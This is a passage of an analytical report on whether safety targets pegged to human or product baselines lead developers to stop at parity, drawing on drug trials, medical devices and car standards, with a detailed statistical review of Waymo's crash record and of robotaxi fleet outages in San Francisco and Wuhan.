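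In a 2008 study, the economists Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found that when regulators fined one mill, other mills cut their discharges too, including mills that were already well below their limits. The threat of punishment can therefore lead even compliant firms to pollute less. Equipment may also remove several pollutants at once, so a mill that installs it to meet the tightest limit will cut other pollutants by more than their limits require.

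Neil Gunningham, Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton compared 14 pulp mills in four countries and found that pressure from neighbours and environmental groups had led mills to do more than the law required. Managers worried that local opposition would make it harder to expand or renew a permit. But the researchers also found that tighter regulation over the decades accounted for much of the industry's improvement, and that mills rarely made very expensive changes without it.

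### When each product has to match the last one

Developers don't control a human baseline, at least at first. Some older targets instead require a new product to match an existing one, so the standard can drift.

In medicine, a new treatment can pass a non-inferiority trial even if it is slightly less effective than the current one, because doctors may accept a small loss of effectiveness in exchange for fewer side effects or a lower price. This creates a risk of biocreep, in which a slightly worse treatment becomes the standard and the next treatment is allowed to be slightly worse still.

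Suppose the original drug cures 80% of patients and each successor cures two percentage points fewer. Each trial has about 320 patients per group and a margin of ten points, both typical for such trials. The table gives the approximate chance that each successor passes.

| Successor | True cure rate | Passes against the previous drug | Passes against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 78% | 70% | 70% |
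| Second | 76% | 67% | 45% |
| Third | 74% | 64% | 22% |
| Fourth | 72% | 62% | 9% |
| Fifth | 70% | 60% | 2.5% |

The fifth drug cures ten fewer patients in every hundred than the original. It would almost certainly fail a trial against the original, but it would probably pass one against the fourth drug. There is about an 11% chance that every drug in the chain passes its trial, even though each is worse than the one before it.

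Careless trials make this worse. Mo, Lim and colleagues (2020) explain in *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* that patients who switch to the other group's treatment blur the difference between the two, so an inferior drug looks equivalent. They simulate a chain of four treatments, the last 40% less effective than the original standard. If 30% of patients in each group switched, the last treatment had a 7% chance of acceptance. In a well-run trial, even the first step down had only a 2% chance, because each treatment was much worse than the one before.

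Biocreep requires a run of bad luck or bad candidates, and it seems to be uncommon. Everson-Stewart and Emerson's simulation study, *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2010), found it rare unless the comparison drug's effect changed from one trial to the next, as can happen when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic. The new drug then has to match only what remains of the old one's benefit.

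Real trials also give some reassurance. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, searched an American register for non-inferiority trials conducted between 2000 and 2007 and obtained results for 63 of the 74 completed trials that met their criteria. The new treatments were better than the old ones on average, though the abstract doesn't say by how much. They concluded that a general decline was "not imminent, at least on average". Companies had only to show that new treatments were not much worse than old ones, but this had not lowered the average quality of the treatments they produced.

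This is probably the best evidence against a simple version of the stopping claim, but an average can hide individual chains that get worse. The 11 trials without results may also have gone badly. And drug companies have reasons to aim above the margin, since doctors are unlikely to prescribe a new drug that is only almost as good.

Gladstone and Vach later reached a gloomier conclusion. Their 2014 paper, *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, used the margins and sample sizes of 174 trials to simulate how often each would pass a worse treatment. In the median trial, a treatment that passed had a 56% chance of being worse than the one it was compared with. This figure depends on their assumption that 69% of the treatments entering such trials are worse. When they assumed 50%, the average chance fell to 36%. The positive average in their earlier study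 fits the second assumption better, so the 56% may well be too pessimistic. Under both assumptions, the trials removed some of the worse treatments but passed many others.

The usual remedy is to keep one fixed point of comparison. *A victim of its own progress* (Lev, Borovoi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on migraine drugs, proposes tying each margin at least partly to the original trials in which the reference drug beat a placebo. This would stop a company from using up the whole margin again with every new product.

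### Medical devices and their ancestors

American medical devices can drift in a different way. Most devices of moderate risk reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer has to convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate, but does not have to prove directly that the new device is safe and effective. The two must have the same intended use, and any technological differences must not raise new questions of safety or effectiveness. Once cleared, the new device can serve as a predicate for the next.

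Hines, Lurie and colleagues (2010), in *Left to Their Own Devices*, report that only 10–15% of these applications contained any clinical data. They trace one chain through three products:

1. In 1995 the FDA cleared the Remedi HS, a system that tested for illegal drugs.
2. In 2005 it cleared BioPlex 2200 software, which helps diagnose autoimmune disease by comparing a patient's blood results with a database, as equivalent to the Remedi HS.
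3. In 2008 it cleared the Pathwork test, which identifies where in the body a tumour began, as equivalent to the BioPlex software.

A drug test thus became the ancestor of a cancer test because all three products use a computer to compare samples with stored examples. Critics call this predicate creep. It differs from biocreep because no product in the chain has to be worse than the one before it. The Pathwork test may work very well, but an earlier product's ability to detect drugs isn't evidence of that. Hines and colleagues worked for the campaign group Public Citizen and chose the example to make a point, so it doesn't show how common such chains are.

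More recently, Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, found 50 devices in the family tree of the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot. The devices span 15 regulatory categories, including operating tables and surgical gauze. They also describe a metal-on-metal hip implant whose manufacturer matched different features to different predicates. Each feature had a track record, but nobody had tested the combination in patients. The manufacturer had to recall the implant because it shed particles.

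In *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States*, Pai (2021) used software to compare the written descriptions of devices with those of their predicates, which is a crude measure of how similar their engineering is. The typical similarity has changed little since 2003, which suggests that the FDA has not become laxer about how much a device may differ from its predicate. But even if those differences stay the same size, they can add up over a chain of devices. Pai also found that every device then on the market for giving patients nitric oxide descended from one that its manufacturer had recalled for design flaws, though the later devices may have corrected those flaws.

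An equivalence rule can also hold a field back without any drift, because it lets a manufacturer compare a new device with an old predicate even when better devices exist. In 2018 the FDA said that nearly a fifth of clearances relied on a predicate more than ten years old.

### Targets that rise

Japan's Top Runner programme bases its standards on the best product on the market. Ito and Sallee explain that, for cars, the government sets each weight class's new standard a certain percentage above the fuel efficiency of the best model in that class. Manufacturers then have until a target year to bring the average fuel efficiency of the cars they sell up to that level. Any company that builds a more efficient car raises the next standard for all manufacturers.

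This could produce the ratchet effect, though the leader gets some advantage because its rivals have further to go. The programme also excludes cars with alternative power trains from setting the standard, so other manufacturers don't have to match a hybrid.

According to official figures, Japanese room air conditioners became about two-thirds more efficient between 1997 and 2004, slightly more than the government had expected. But there is no comparison to show how much they would have improved without the programme, and a target that nearly everyone meets may simply have been easy. Cars improved less. In Ito and Sallee's data, the average fuel economy of the models on sale rose by only 7% between 2001 and 2013, while their average weight rose by 19%. These averages count every model equally, regardless of sales, so they don't measure the cars people bought. A standard that rises over time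 can still leave companies an easier way to comply, such as making heavier cars.

Euro NCAP, which has crash-tested new cars since 1997, relies on publicity rather than law. It revises its tests every few years so that the same car would score worse later. The Fiat Punto earned five stars in 2005 and none in 2017, when Fiat was still selling much the same design. The car remained legal to sell.

In 2002 the Swedish researchers Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall compared crash-test ratings with real collisions and found that cars with three or four stars had about 30% less risk of serious or fatal injury than cars with fewer stars. This supports the tests as a measure of safety, but it doesn't show how much the ratings improved car safety, because regulators were tightening the legal minimum and safety technology was becoming cheaper at the same time.

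Manufacturers may also improve only the things that are tested. In 2012, the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety began crashing the front corner on the driver's side of cars into a barrier, and carmakers strengthened their designs. Four years later, it ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small sport utility vehicles that had earned its top rating for the driver's side. Only one did equally well. The engineers knew how to protect the passenger, since they had already solved the same problem for the driver. The institute then began rating the passenger's side too.

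British workplace law takes a third approach and sets no fixed level of safety. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, employers must protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Safety engineers usually describe this as reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". The meaning comes largely from a 1949 case about a miner who died when an underground roadway collapsed, in which the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

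The British duty is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In Shavell's example of negligence, high care costs 3 more than moderate care but prevents only 2 more in losses. A cost of one and a half times the benefit is probably not grossly disproportionate, so the British duty could require high care. If the extra cost fell to 1, the duty would clearly require high care, without a new rule. An employer whose record matches the industry average must still take the next reasonable precaution.

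In 1974, 651 employees in Great Britain died in accidents at work. In recent years the figure has been below 150, even with self-employed people included. But over that period Britain closed nearly all its coal mines and much of its heavy industry, and deaths at work also fell in many countries with different laws. The duty also has a practical weakness, because employers know far more than inspectors about what a precaution would cost. The Act tries to deal with this by making an accused employer prove that nothing more was reasonably practicable.

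### Which of these lessons apply to AI

An AI developer can follow a target more closely when its system makes the relevant errors often. A content-moderation company can check thousands of decisions a day and set its software's cut-off to land almost exactly on the required rate, much as a Japanese carmaker could add 20 kilograms to a car. A driverless-car company cannot aim so precisely at a death rate that takes hundreds of millions of miles to measure. Like a paper mill with unpredictable discharges, it will want a large margin if regulators punish failures. Bunching at parity is therefore more likely in moderation than in road deaths.

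Human baselines that vary by type of road closely resemble the Japanese weight classes, because a company can make its target easier by choosing where to drive. This is not necessarily bad, because replacing drivers on the most dangerous roads might save the most lives. It becomes a problem if the categories are so broad that a company can drive on the safest roads in a category and take credit for beating a baseline drawn from all the roads in that category.

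Biocreep applies less well to human-baseline targets for AI. As long as regulators compare each AI system with people, a slightly worse system does not lower the standard for the next one. That protection disappears if regulators start comparing new systems with older ones, as 510(k) clearance allows, or if the people in the baseline have come to depend on AI.

Rising targets may work better for software than for cars or air conditioners. A stricter Euro NCAP test doesn't make a Punto already on the road any safer, but a developer can update the software in every vehicle in its fleet. Regulators could therefore apply a higher minimum to existing systems as well as new ones, provided that developers test updates carefully enough to avoid introducing a fault across the whole fleet at once. A duty like the British one would go further by requiring a developer to use a cheap precaution as soon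 as it became available, even if the system had already passed parity.

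## Crash records of driverless cars

Waymo has the best-documented safety record of any driverless fleet. American operators must report their automated cars' crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but not how far the cars drove. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), Waymo is the only major robotaxi company that publishes its driverless mileage. Outsiders can therefore calculate its crash rate and track how it changed after Waymo passed parity with human drivers. Waymo's advantage over human drivers in injury crashes has hardly changed since 2025. That looks a little like the plateau we would expect if developers stopped at parity, but Waymo's injury-crash rate is far below that of human drivers.

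### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Waymo compares its cars' crash rate with that of everyone who drives in the same places. For each city, it starts with the crashes police recorded and the miles people drove. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its driverless mileage is still small. Three further choices affect the result considerably.

Waymo counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. When two people's cars collide, there is one crash but two drivers have crashed, whereas a Waymo usually collides with a car driven by a person, so only one Waymo has crashed. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the lower number would make its cars look much worse than they are.

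Waymo also corrects for crashes that people don't report to police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so every 68 recorded crashes represent about 100 actual ones, and the correction raises the human injury-crash rate by 47%. Waymo applies it to injury crashes as a whole, but not to serious injuries or airbag deployments.

The last adjustment is for location. Waymo divides each city into cells of about half a square mile and calculates

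*B* = Σ *w*ᵢ · (*c*ᵢ / *m*ᵢ),

where *c*ᵢ is the number of human crashes in cell *i*, *m*ᵢ the miles people drove there, and *w*ᵢ the share of Waymo's own miles in that cell. Suppose people have 8 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. The city average is 3.2. If Waymo does half its driving downtown, its benchmark is 5. In its release notes, Waymo (2025) reports that this weighting raised the human injury rate by 29% when the company introduced it in October 2024.

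These adjustments are reasonable, but the last two make Waymo look better. Waymo's latest figures show 82% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would be 74%. Without the location weighting either, and assuming it still adds 29% to the benchmark, the reduction would be about 66%, which is still far past parity.

The comparison includes crashes regardless of fault, but only those in which something touches a Waymo in traffic. If a Waymo blocked a lane and two other cars collided while avoiding it, that crash would not count against Waymo. The same limit applies to human drivers in the police data.

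### Seven releases

Waymo replaces the figures on its safety page every few months, but older figures are still available in copies of the page and in press reports. Highways News' *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer* gives the results at 22 million miles, and EVMagz gives those at 96 million. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) dates the next release to September 2025.

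| Data up to | Driverless miles (millions) | Fewer serious-injury crashes | Fewer airbag crashes | Fewer injury crashes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7.1 | – | – | 85% | Waymo |
| June 2024 | 22 | – | 84% | 73% | Highways News |
| June 2025 | 96 | 91% | 79% | – | EVMagz |
| September 2025 | 127.2 | 90% | 82% | 81% | Waymo |
| December 2025 | 170.7 | 92% | 83% | 82% | Waymo |
| March 2026 | 220.6 | 94% | 82% | 82% | Waymo |
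| June 2026 | 271.3 | 95% | 82% | 82% | Waymo |

The early 85% figure comes from about three injury crashes, so Waymo's true advantage at the time could have been much smaller or larger. The 73% at 22 million miles predates the location weighting. With the later benchmark it would have been about 79%, so most of the apparent improvement from 73% to 82% came from the change of method. Measured the same way, the advantage has grown by about three percentage points since mid-2024, while the mileage has grown twelvefold.

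The number of serious-injury crashes is the same in each of the last four releases, although the rise from 90% to 95% in that column seems to show steady progress. Waymo had three such crashes by September 2025 and still had three in June 2026, after another 144 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 28 over those additional miles.

All three crashes happened in the first 127 million miles. The run without another since then is remarkable, but there would be about a 10% chance of this pattern even if the risk per mile had never changed. Recent crashes may also be missing, because Waymo counts a serious injury only after it obtains a police report confirming it.

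### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines*, in July 2026. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) addressed the reporting problem by removing minor incidents from the companies' totals instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total. They read the crash descriptions that companies filed between 2021 and 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police.

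The original database had 1,692 records. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, of which 736 were real crashes on public roads that happened with the automation engaged and had a usable description. The three researchers judged that 159 of these were definitely or possibly worth reporting. Of those 159, 64 involved Waymo's driverless cars, which had driven 50 million miles.

| City | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
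|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction is 60% to 75%. The Austin figure is close to meaningless because it is based on two crashes.

San Francisco is Waymo's best city in the company's own figures, with 90% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, but in the IIHS table only Austin is worse. The main difference is probably the human benchmark. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including suburbs, while Waymo weights its benchmark toward the streets its cars use most. Waymo also says in its release notes that California police data omit many crashes that only damage property, though that should affect Los Angeles too. When the IIHS researchers counted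 only crashes with injuries, Waymo's advantage in San Francisco rose from 35% to 76%.

For injury crashes in all four cities, the two methods give similar results, 81% and 82%. The human injury rate in the IIHS study is 1.49 per million miles, while Waymo's current benchmark is 3.77, two and a half times as high. But Teoh and colleagues also counted far fewer of Waymo's minor injuries. Because the two methods have different biases, their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

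### Why the injury figure has stayed near 82%

The plateau may be an artefact of averaging. Each release covers every driverless mile since the service began, so recent progress barely affects the total. If Waymo's cars had halved their injury-crash rate in the spring of 2026, the published reduction would have risen by little more than one percentage point.

We can avoid this problem by calculating results for the added miles alone. Waymo publishes the number of injury crashes avoided and the percentage reduction. In the latest release, the 841 avoided crashes are 82.12% of the benchmark, so human drivers would have had 1,024 crashes and Waymo had 183. Doing the same for earlier releases and subtracting their totals from later ones gives the results below.

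| Period | Miles added (millions) | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's injury crashes | Waymo's rate per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To September 2025 | 127.2 | 505 | 94 | 0.74 | 81% |
| October to December 2025 | 43.6 | 161 | 28 | 0.64 | 83% |
| January to March 2026 | 49.9 | 197 | 34 | 0.68 | 83% |
| April to June 2026 | 50.7 | 161 | 27 | 0.53 | 83% |

(The third row includes some older miles from Atlanta, which Waymo first added to the comparison in March.)

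Averaging therefore hid only a small improvement. Relative to people, the cars did slightly better on the newer miles than on the older ones, and then stayed at 83% for three quarters. Their own crash rate fell more clearly, from 0.74 per million miles up to September 2025 to 0.62 afterwards, a drop of about 16%. With so few crashes, though, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

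Waymo's rate fell while its advantage stayed the same because the human benchmark fell too. The benchmark was about 3.2 injury crashes per million miles for the miles added between April and June, compared with 3.9 for those added in the previous quarter. Most of the change came from San Francisco, where the benchmark for all miles to date fell from 7.25 to 6.71. Unless Waymo also recalculated the benchmark for older miles, the new miles there must have had a benchmark of only about 4.4. Waymo may have expanded into quieter parts of the Bay Area, in which case its cars had easier driving and the lower benchmark is fair. Either way, using the September benchmark would only have raised the latest headline reduction from 82% to 83%.

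New cities don't explain the plateau either. Atlanta entered the data with an 86% reduction, above the average. Los Angeles, where Waymo's advantage is smallest, grew from a fifth of the mileage to a quarter, but the reduction within each city was also fairly flat. Between September and June, it rose from 62% to 65% in Los Angeles, from 81% to 84% in Austin and from 89% to 90% in San Francisco. It stayed at 71% in Phoenix, Waymo's oldest market.

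The best explanation is probably other people's driving. The Waymo was standing still in nearly half of the 64 crashes, and Teoh and colleagues judged that it was not the main contributor in 54 of them. If Waymo eliminated the other ten, its crash rate would fall from 1.28 to 1.08 per million miles, which would move it only from 68% to 73% below the human rate.

This limit isn't fixed, because a car can make it easier or harder for others to avoid hitting it. A car that brakes late and hard gives the driver behind less time to react. In the IIHS study, drivers rear-ended Waymos 40% less often than they did human-driven cars, though with 13 such crashes the true difference could be zero.

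Waymo may also have used some of its engineering progress to grow, much as American carmakers used better engines to build heavier cars. Its total mileage more than doubled in nine months. Keeping the crash rate steady while expanding that fast may take a lot of safety work, none of which would show up as a lower rate. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "consistency of safety performance" stands out in the latest update. A critic could reasonably reply that satisficing would also produce consistent results.

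### Which crashes remain

Waymo's cars have fewer crashes of every common type than human drivers do, but the reduction varies widely by type. The table shows the main types of injury crash up to June 2026.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
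| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Secondary, following another collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Intersection crashes make up 39% of human drivers' crashes and 8% of Waymo's, while front-to-rear crashes make up 17% and 48%. In the IIHS data, a Waymo hit the car in front in two front-to-rear crashes and was hit from behind in 13, whereas for human drivers the two are equally common by definition. People cause many intersection crashes by running a red light or misjudging a gap. Software can avoid both mistakes, but it has much less control over whether the driver behind hits it.

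Excluding front-to-rear and secondary crashes leaves crashes that depend more on Waymo's own driving. For these, Waymo's reduction is 91%, up from 90% in September 2025, though this improvement is again too small to distinguish from chance.

Front-to-rear crashes make up a larger share of the total because other types fell faster, but there are still only about half as many of them as human drivers would have had. The mix of failures has changed, but not in the way critics of parity warn about, and the table shows no new kind of failure.

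Researchers designed the crash categories for human crashes, so they are unlikely to reveal errors particular to driverless cars. A taxi that stops dead in traffic is counted only if somebody hits it, and a Waymo that drove past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone would not be counted. A serious but unusual error can also look ordinary in a table. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a crash in which a Waymo struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries, but these statistics count it as one pedestrian crash like any other.

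### How far the figures can be trusted

Quartz (2026) reports that critics want more independent evaluations, because much of the data comes from Waymo. The company does have limited room to hide crashes. Federal rules oblige it to report every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag, and NHTSA can investigate if the reports look wrong. Mileage is the weaker point, since Waymo supplies it voluntarily and the IIHS researchers had to use the company's figures. But Waymo would have to have overstated its mileage more than threefold for its cars to be only at parity in their study. (Teoh and Kidd also helped to write a checklist for such comparisons with several Waymo employees, so the two groups are not complete strangers.)

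A more serious problem is that many Waymos are empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Nobody was inside the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes, and only 6 of those 31 caused a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 in which the car had passengers. If the empty cars had caused injuries at the same rate as the occupied ones, there would have been about 29 injury crashes instead of 21, and Waymo's advantage by this measure would shrink from 75% to about 66%. Having no driver to injure is arguably a real benefit of driverless cars, but it isn't evidence of better driving. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, so counting crashes with airbag deployments avoids the problem, and Waymo has 82% fewer of those.

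Waymo's safety advantage may also depend on which human-driven cars are used for comparison. CleanTechnica suggests that the numbers might be less impressive if Waymo compared its cars only with new ones that have modern driver assistance. The reinsurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, made a similar comparison using insurance claims from 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Newer equipment therefore explains little of the gap, at least for cars of that age.

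Nobody knows the crash rate of careful and competent drivers, because the miles people drive while sober and attentive aren't recorded. As a rough guide, Koopman's figures suggest that leaving out drunk drivers would lower the death rate by about a quarter. If the injury crash rate fell by as much, Waymo would still have 76% fewer injury crashes than the remaining drivers. A careful driver would have to be more than five times as safe as the average driver to match Waymo.

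Much less is known about deaths. The IIHS study found none in 50 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about one fatal crash over that distance, so a fleet at parity would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo includes deaths in its count of three serious-injury crashes and doesn't report them separately, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result.

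Waymo instead points to a simulation study of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but Waymo built the software and ran the test.

Waymo's cars also drive only on roads the company has mapped in advance, in cities with little snow. Comparing the cars with people who drive on similar streets gives a fairer result for those streets, but it doesn't show how the cars would do in a snowy city such as Minneapolis.

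### Cruise, Tesla and Baidu

Besides Waymo, only General Motors' Cruise had enough crashes in the IIHS study to analyze. It had 41 reportable driverless crashes, 32 of them in San Francisco and nearly all in 2023. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that crash rates for companies other than Waymo can't be calculated without their mileage. Cruise's cars would have needed to drive about 13 million miles in San Francisco for those 32 crashes to match the human rate there.

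The types of crash are a little more informative. Side impacts, where the front of one car hits the side of another, made up 29% of Cruise's crashes and 17% of Waymo's. Another 12% of Cruise's crashes happened while a vehicle was reversing, compared with 2% of Waymo's. The researchers thought the Cruise car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 22% of cases, and the Waymo car in 16%. These differences might mean Cruise's cars drove worse, but the numbers are small, and the two companies drove on different kinds of road.

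In October 2023 another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which struck the person and then dragged them. Cruise ended its driverless service that month, and its downfall had little to do with its crash rate. Koopman and Widen worry about this kind of failure because most human drivers would not drive on with somebody under the car, and one more injury barely changes a yearly total.

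Tesla has to report crashes in the United States, but it doesn't publish its driverless mileage, so a comparable crash rate can't be calculated from its public data. Baidu's main service is in China, and its crashes there don't appear in the American database.

Companies choose whether to publish their mileage. A company has a strong reason to publish if its cars are far safer than human drivers, but little to gain if they are only about as safe. If some developers had stopped at parity, we would therefore probably not be able to tell.

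### What Waymo aims for

Waymo says it aims for an "absence of unreasonable risk" in the software it releases. Matching the average driver is not its published condition for release. Before a new version drives without a human driver, the company breaks down the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria for them and checks the evidence against each criterion. The criteria cover the vehicle's hardware and software, the way it drives, and the company's operations. A separate safety case then explains why this process is adequate. Waymo uses crash statistics after release to check whether the process worked, and says they are not meant to establish what is safe enough.

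Waymo's safety page gives no numerical threshold, so outsiders can't tell how far beyond parity the company wants to be. The only human comparator it describes is a simulated driver who is sober and watching the road, which is a much stricter standard than the average driver. Some of what looks like overshoot may therefore be Waymo meeting its own target. If Waymo stopped at that target, its safety would plateau well past parity, and satisficing could still be the cause.

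Waymo also has strong reasons to be safe that are unrelated to human baselines. Uber's test programme ended after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise's ended after a crash in 2023. A company that could lose its whole business after one bad crash resembles the strong developer in the economic model, which goes past parity with or without a target.

Waymo has reached less than a fifth of the human injury rate on ordinary city streets. This refutes the claim that every developer stops at parity, and it is evidence against the view that parity is a technical limit. But it is very weak evidence of how a human-baseline target affects the companies that work under one, because no American law required Waymo to match a human crash rate before it carried passengers, and no otherwise identical company faced a different rule.

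A better test may come once the British and UNECE standards apply. If Waymo's injury rate in a country with a legal minimum stayed as far below the local human rate as it is in Phoenix or Los Angeles, that would suggest the minimum had not led Waymo to stop there. Evidence from weaker developers would be more useful, because they are the most likely to stop improving once they meet the minimum. To get that evidence, regulators would have to make every operator report its mileage by month and place, as Teoh and colleagues recommend.

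## Reports of fleet-wide failures

Crash statistics record vehicles individually, so failures that affect a whole fleet at once are easier to find in reports by regulators, city officials and journalists. These reports contain enough detail to reconstruct two mass stoppages and an error that Waymo's cars repeatedly made around school buses.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals began going dark around noon. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. When a car's software can't determine whether the car can go, it sends a remote worker a request for confirmation, and the car waits for the reply.

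According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, the cars operated adequately for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume, the remote staff fell behind, and some cars waited at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

A modest surge can have this effect because a backlog builds whenever requests arrive faster than the remote staff can answer them. Suppose the staff can answer 40 requests a minute. If 35 arrive each minute, no car waits long. If 50 arrive, the backlog grows by ten a minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and the last will wait seven and a half minutes. These numbers are invented, because Waymo has declined to disclose how many remote workers it has per car. Waiting cars also block other cars. In *On Waymo's Traffic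 Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and suspected that the industry manages its request queues badly and treats each car as independent when it is part of a system.

The cars had asked for confirmation since the company's early deployment. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), this practice had worked in smaller outages, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Waiting for a human to check is cautious for a single car, but it creates a shared point of failure when several hundred cars rely on the same group of humans.

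The county transportation authority, SFCTA, writes that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled, but that figure almost certainly counts stoppages rather than cars. Waymo reported 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, but only 829 of its cars drove there during those hours, an average of nearly two stops per car. The company's entire fleet, across five metropolitan areas, was a little over 2,500 vehicles, according to World Auto Forum's *California examines incidents of stalled Waymo robotaxis after San Francisco power outage*.

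Even Waymo's count of 1,593 stops overstates the failures at dark signals, because it includes cars held up by ordinary congestion. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, people had to retrieve the car manually. SFCTA counted at least 63 of these retrievals, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage.

SFCTA reports that at least three of the stopped cars directly hindered the emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. City officials also complained that Waymo once took almost an hour to respond to them.

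Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to tell the whole fleet that a region has lost power. A Waymo manager explains that cars in such a region no longer need to contact remote assistance at traffic signals that have lost power (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This should prevent the same queue from forming, but it also removes a human check when the streets are most confusing.

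### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

From 20:57 one evening, cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, halted on main roads and elevated expressways in Wuhan, though there had been no blackout. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports a traffic officer's estimate that 100 or more cars stopped. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China’s Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) describes several rear-end collisions, emergency buttons that failed and passengers who waited up to two hours. Police reported no injuries.

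The only official explanation is the police's preliminary finding of a "system failure". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars had stopped together. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, also quotes a passenger whose car played a message that gave a "network issue" as the cause. That fits Zhu's theory, but an automated message doesn't establish what went wrong.

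Wuhan's transport bureau promised on 2 April to publish its findings. Baidu's cars returned to some outer districts of the city in August, but the company had still not disclosed the cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

Chinese regulators responded to the Baidu outage by suspending new permits in April, which prevented every robotaxi company from adding cars, starting tests or entering new cities, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Existing services elsewhere continued. The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reports that regulators gradually resumed issuing permits after a national safety review ended in late June. Both articles rely on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

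A draft national standard completed in June would require cars to use their on-board systems to handle a lost connection, without relying on remote help, as the news portal 凤凰网 reported in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026). The rule does not compare the cars with human drivers, and such a comparison would be hard to write because taxi drivers do not all stop in the middle of the road when their dispatcher's computer crashes.

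### The school buses

American drivers generally must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the fault to one software release. The cars already had a feature that made them move when they were blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. The release, dated 20 August, changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. Cars that were correctly waiting for a school bus then sometimes calculated that they were blocking it, and moved off.

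Waymo put this release on most of its fleet in mid-September and recorded the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers identified the fault in October, and the company installed a correction on every affected car between 5 and 17 November. In December it formally recalled 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

Releasing software to a few cars first, the usual protection against fleet-wide faults, works poorly against an error this rare. When NHTSA opened its investigation in October, it put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week. At that rate, twelve citations in roughly seven weeks is about one per 1.2 million miles. A trial on 5% of the fleet would have covered 100,000 miles a week and taken about 12 weeks on average to produce one citation.

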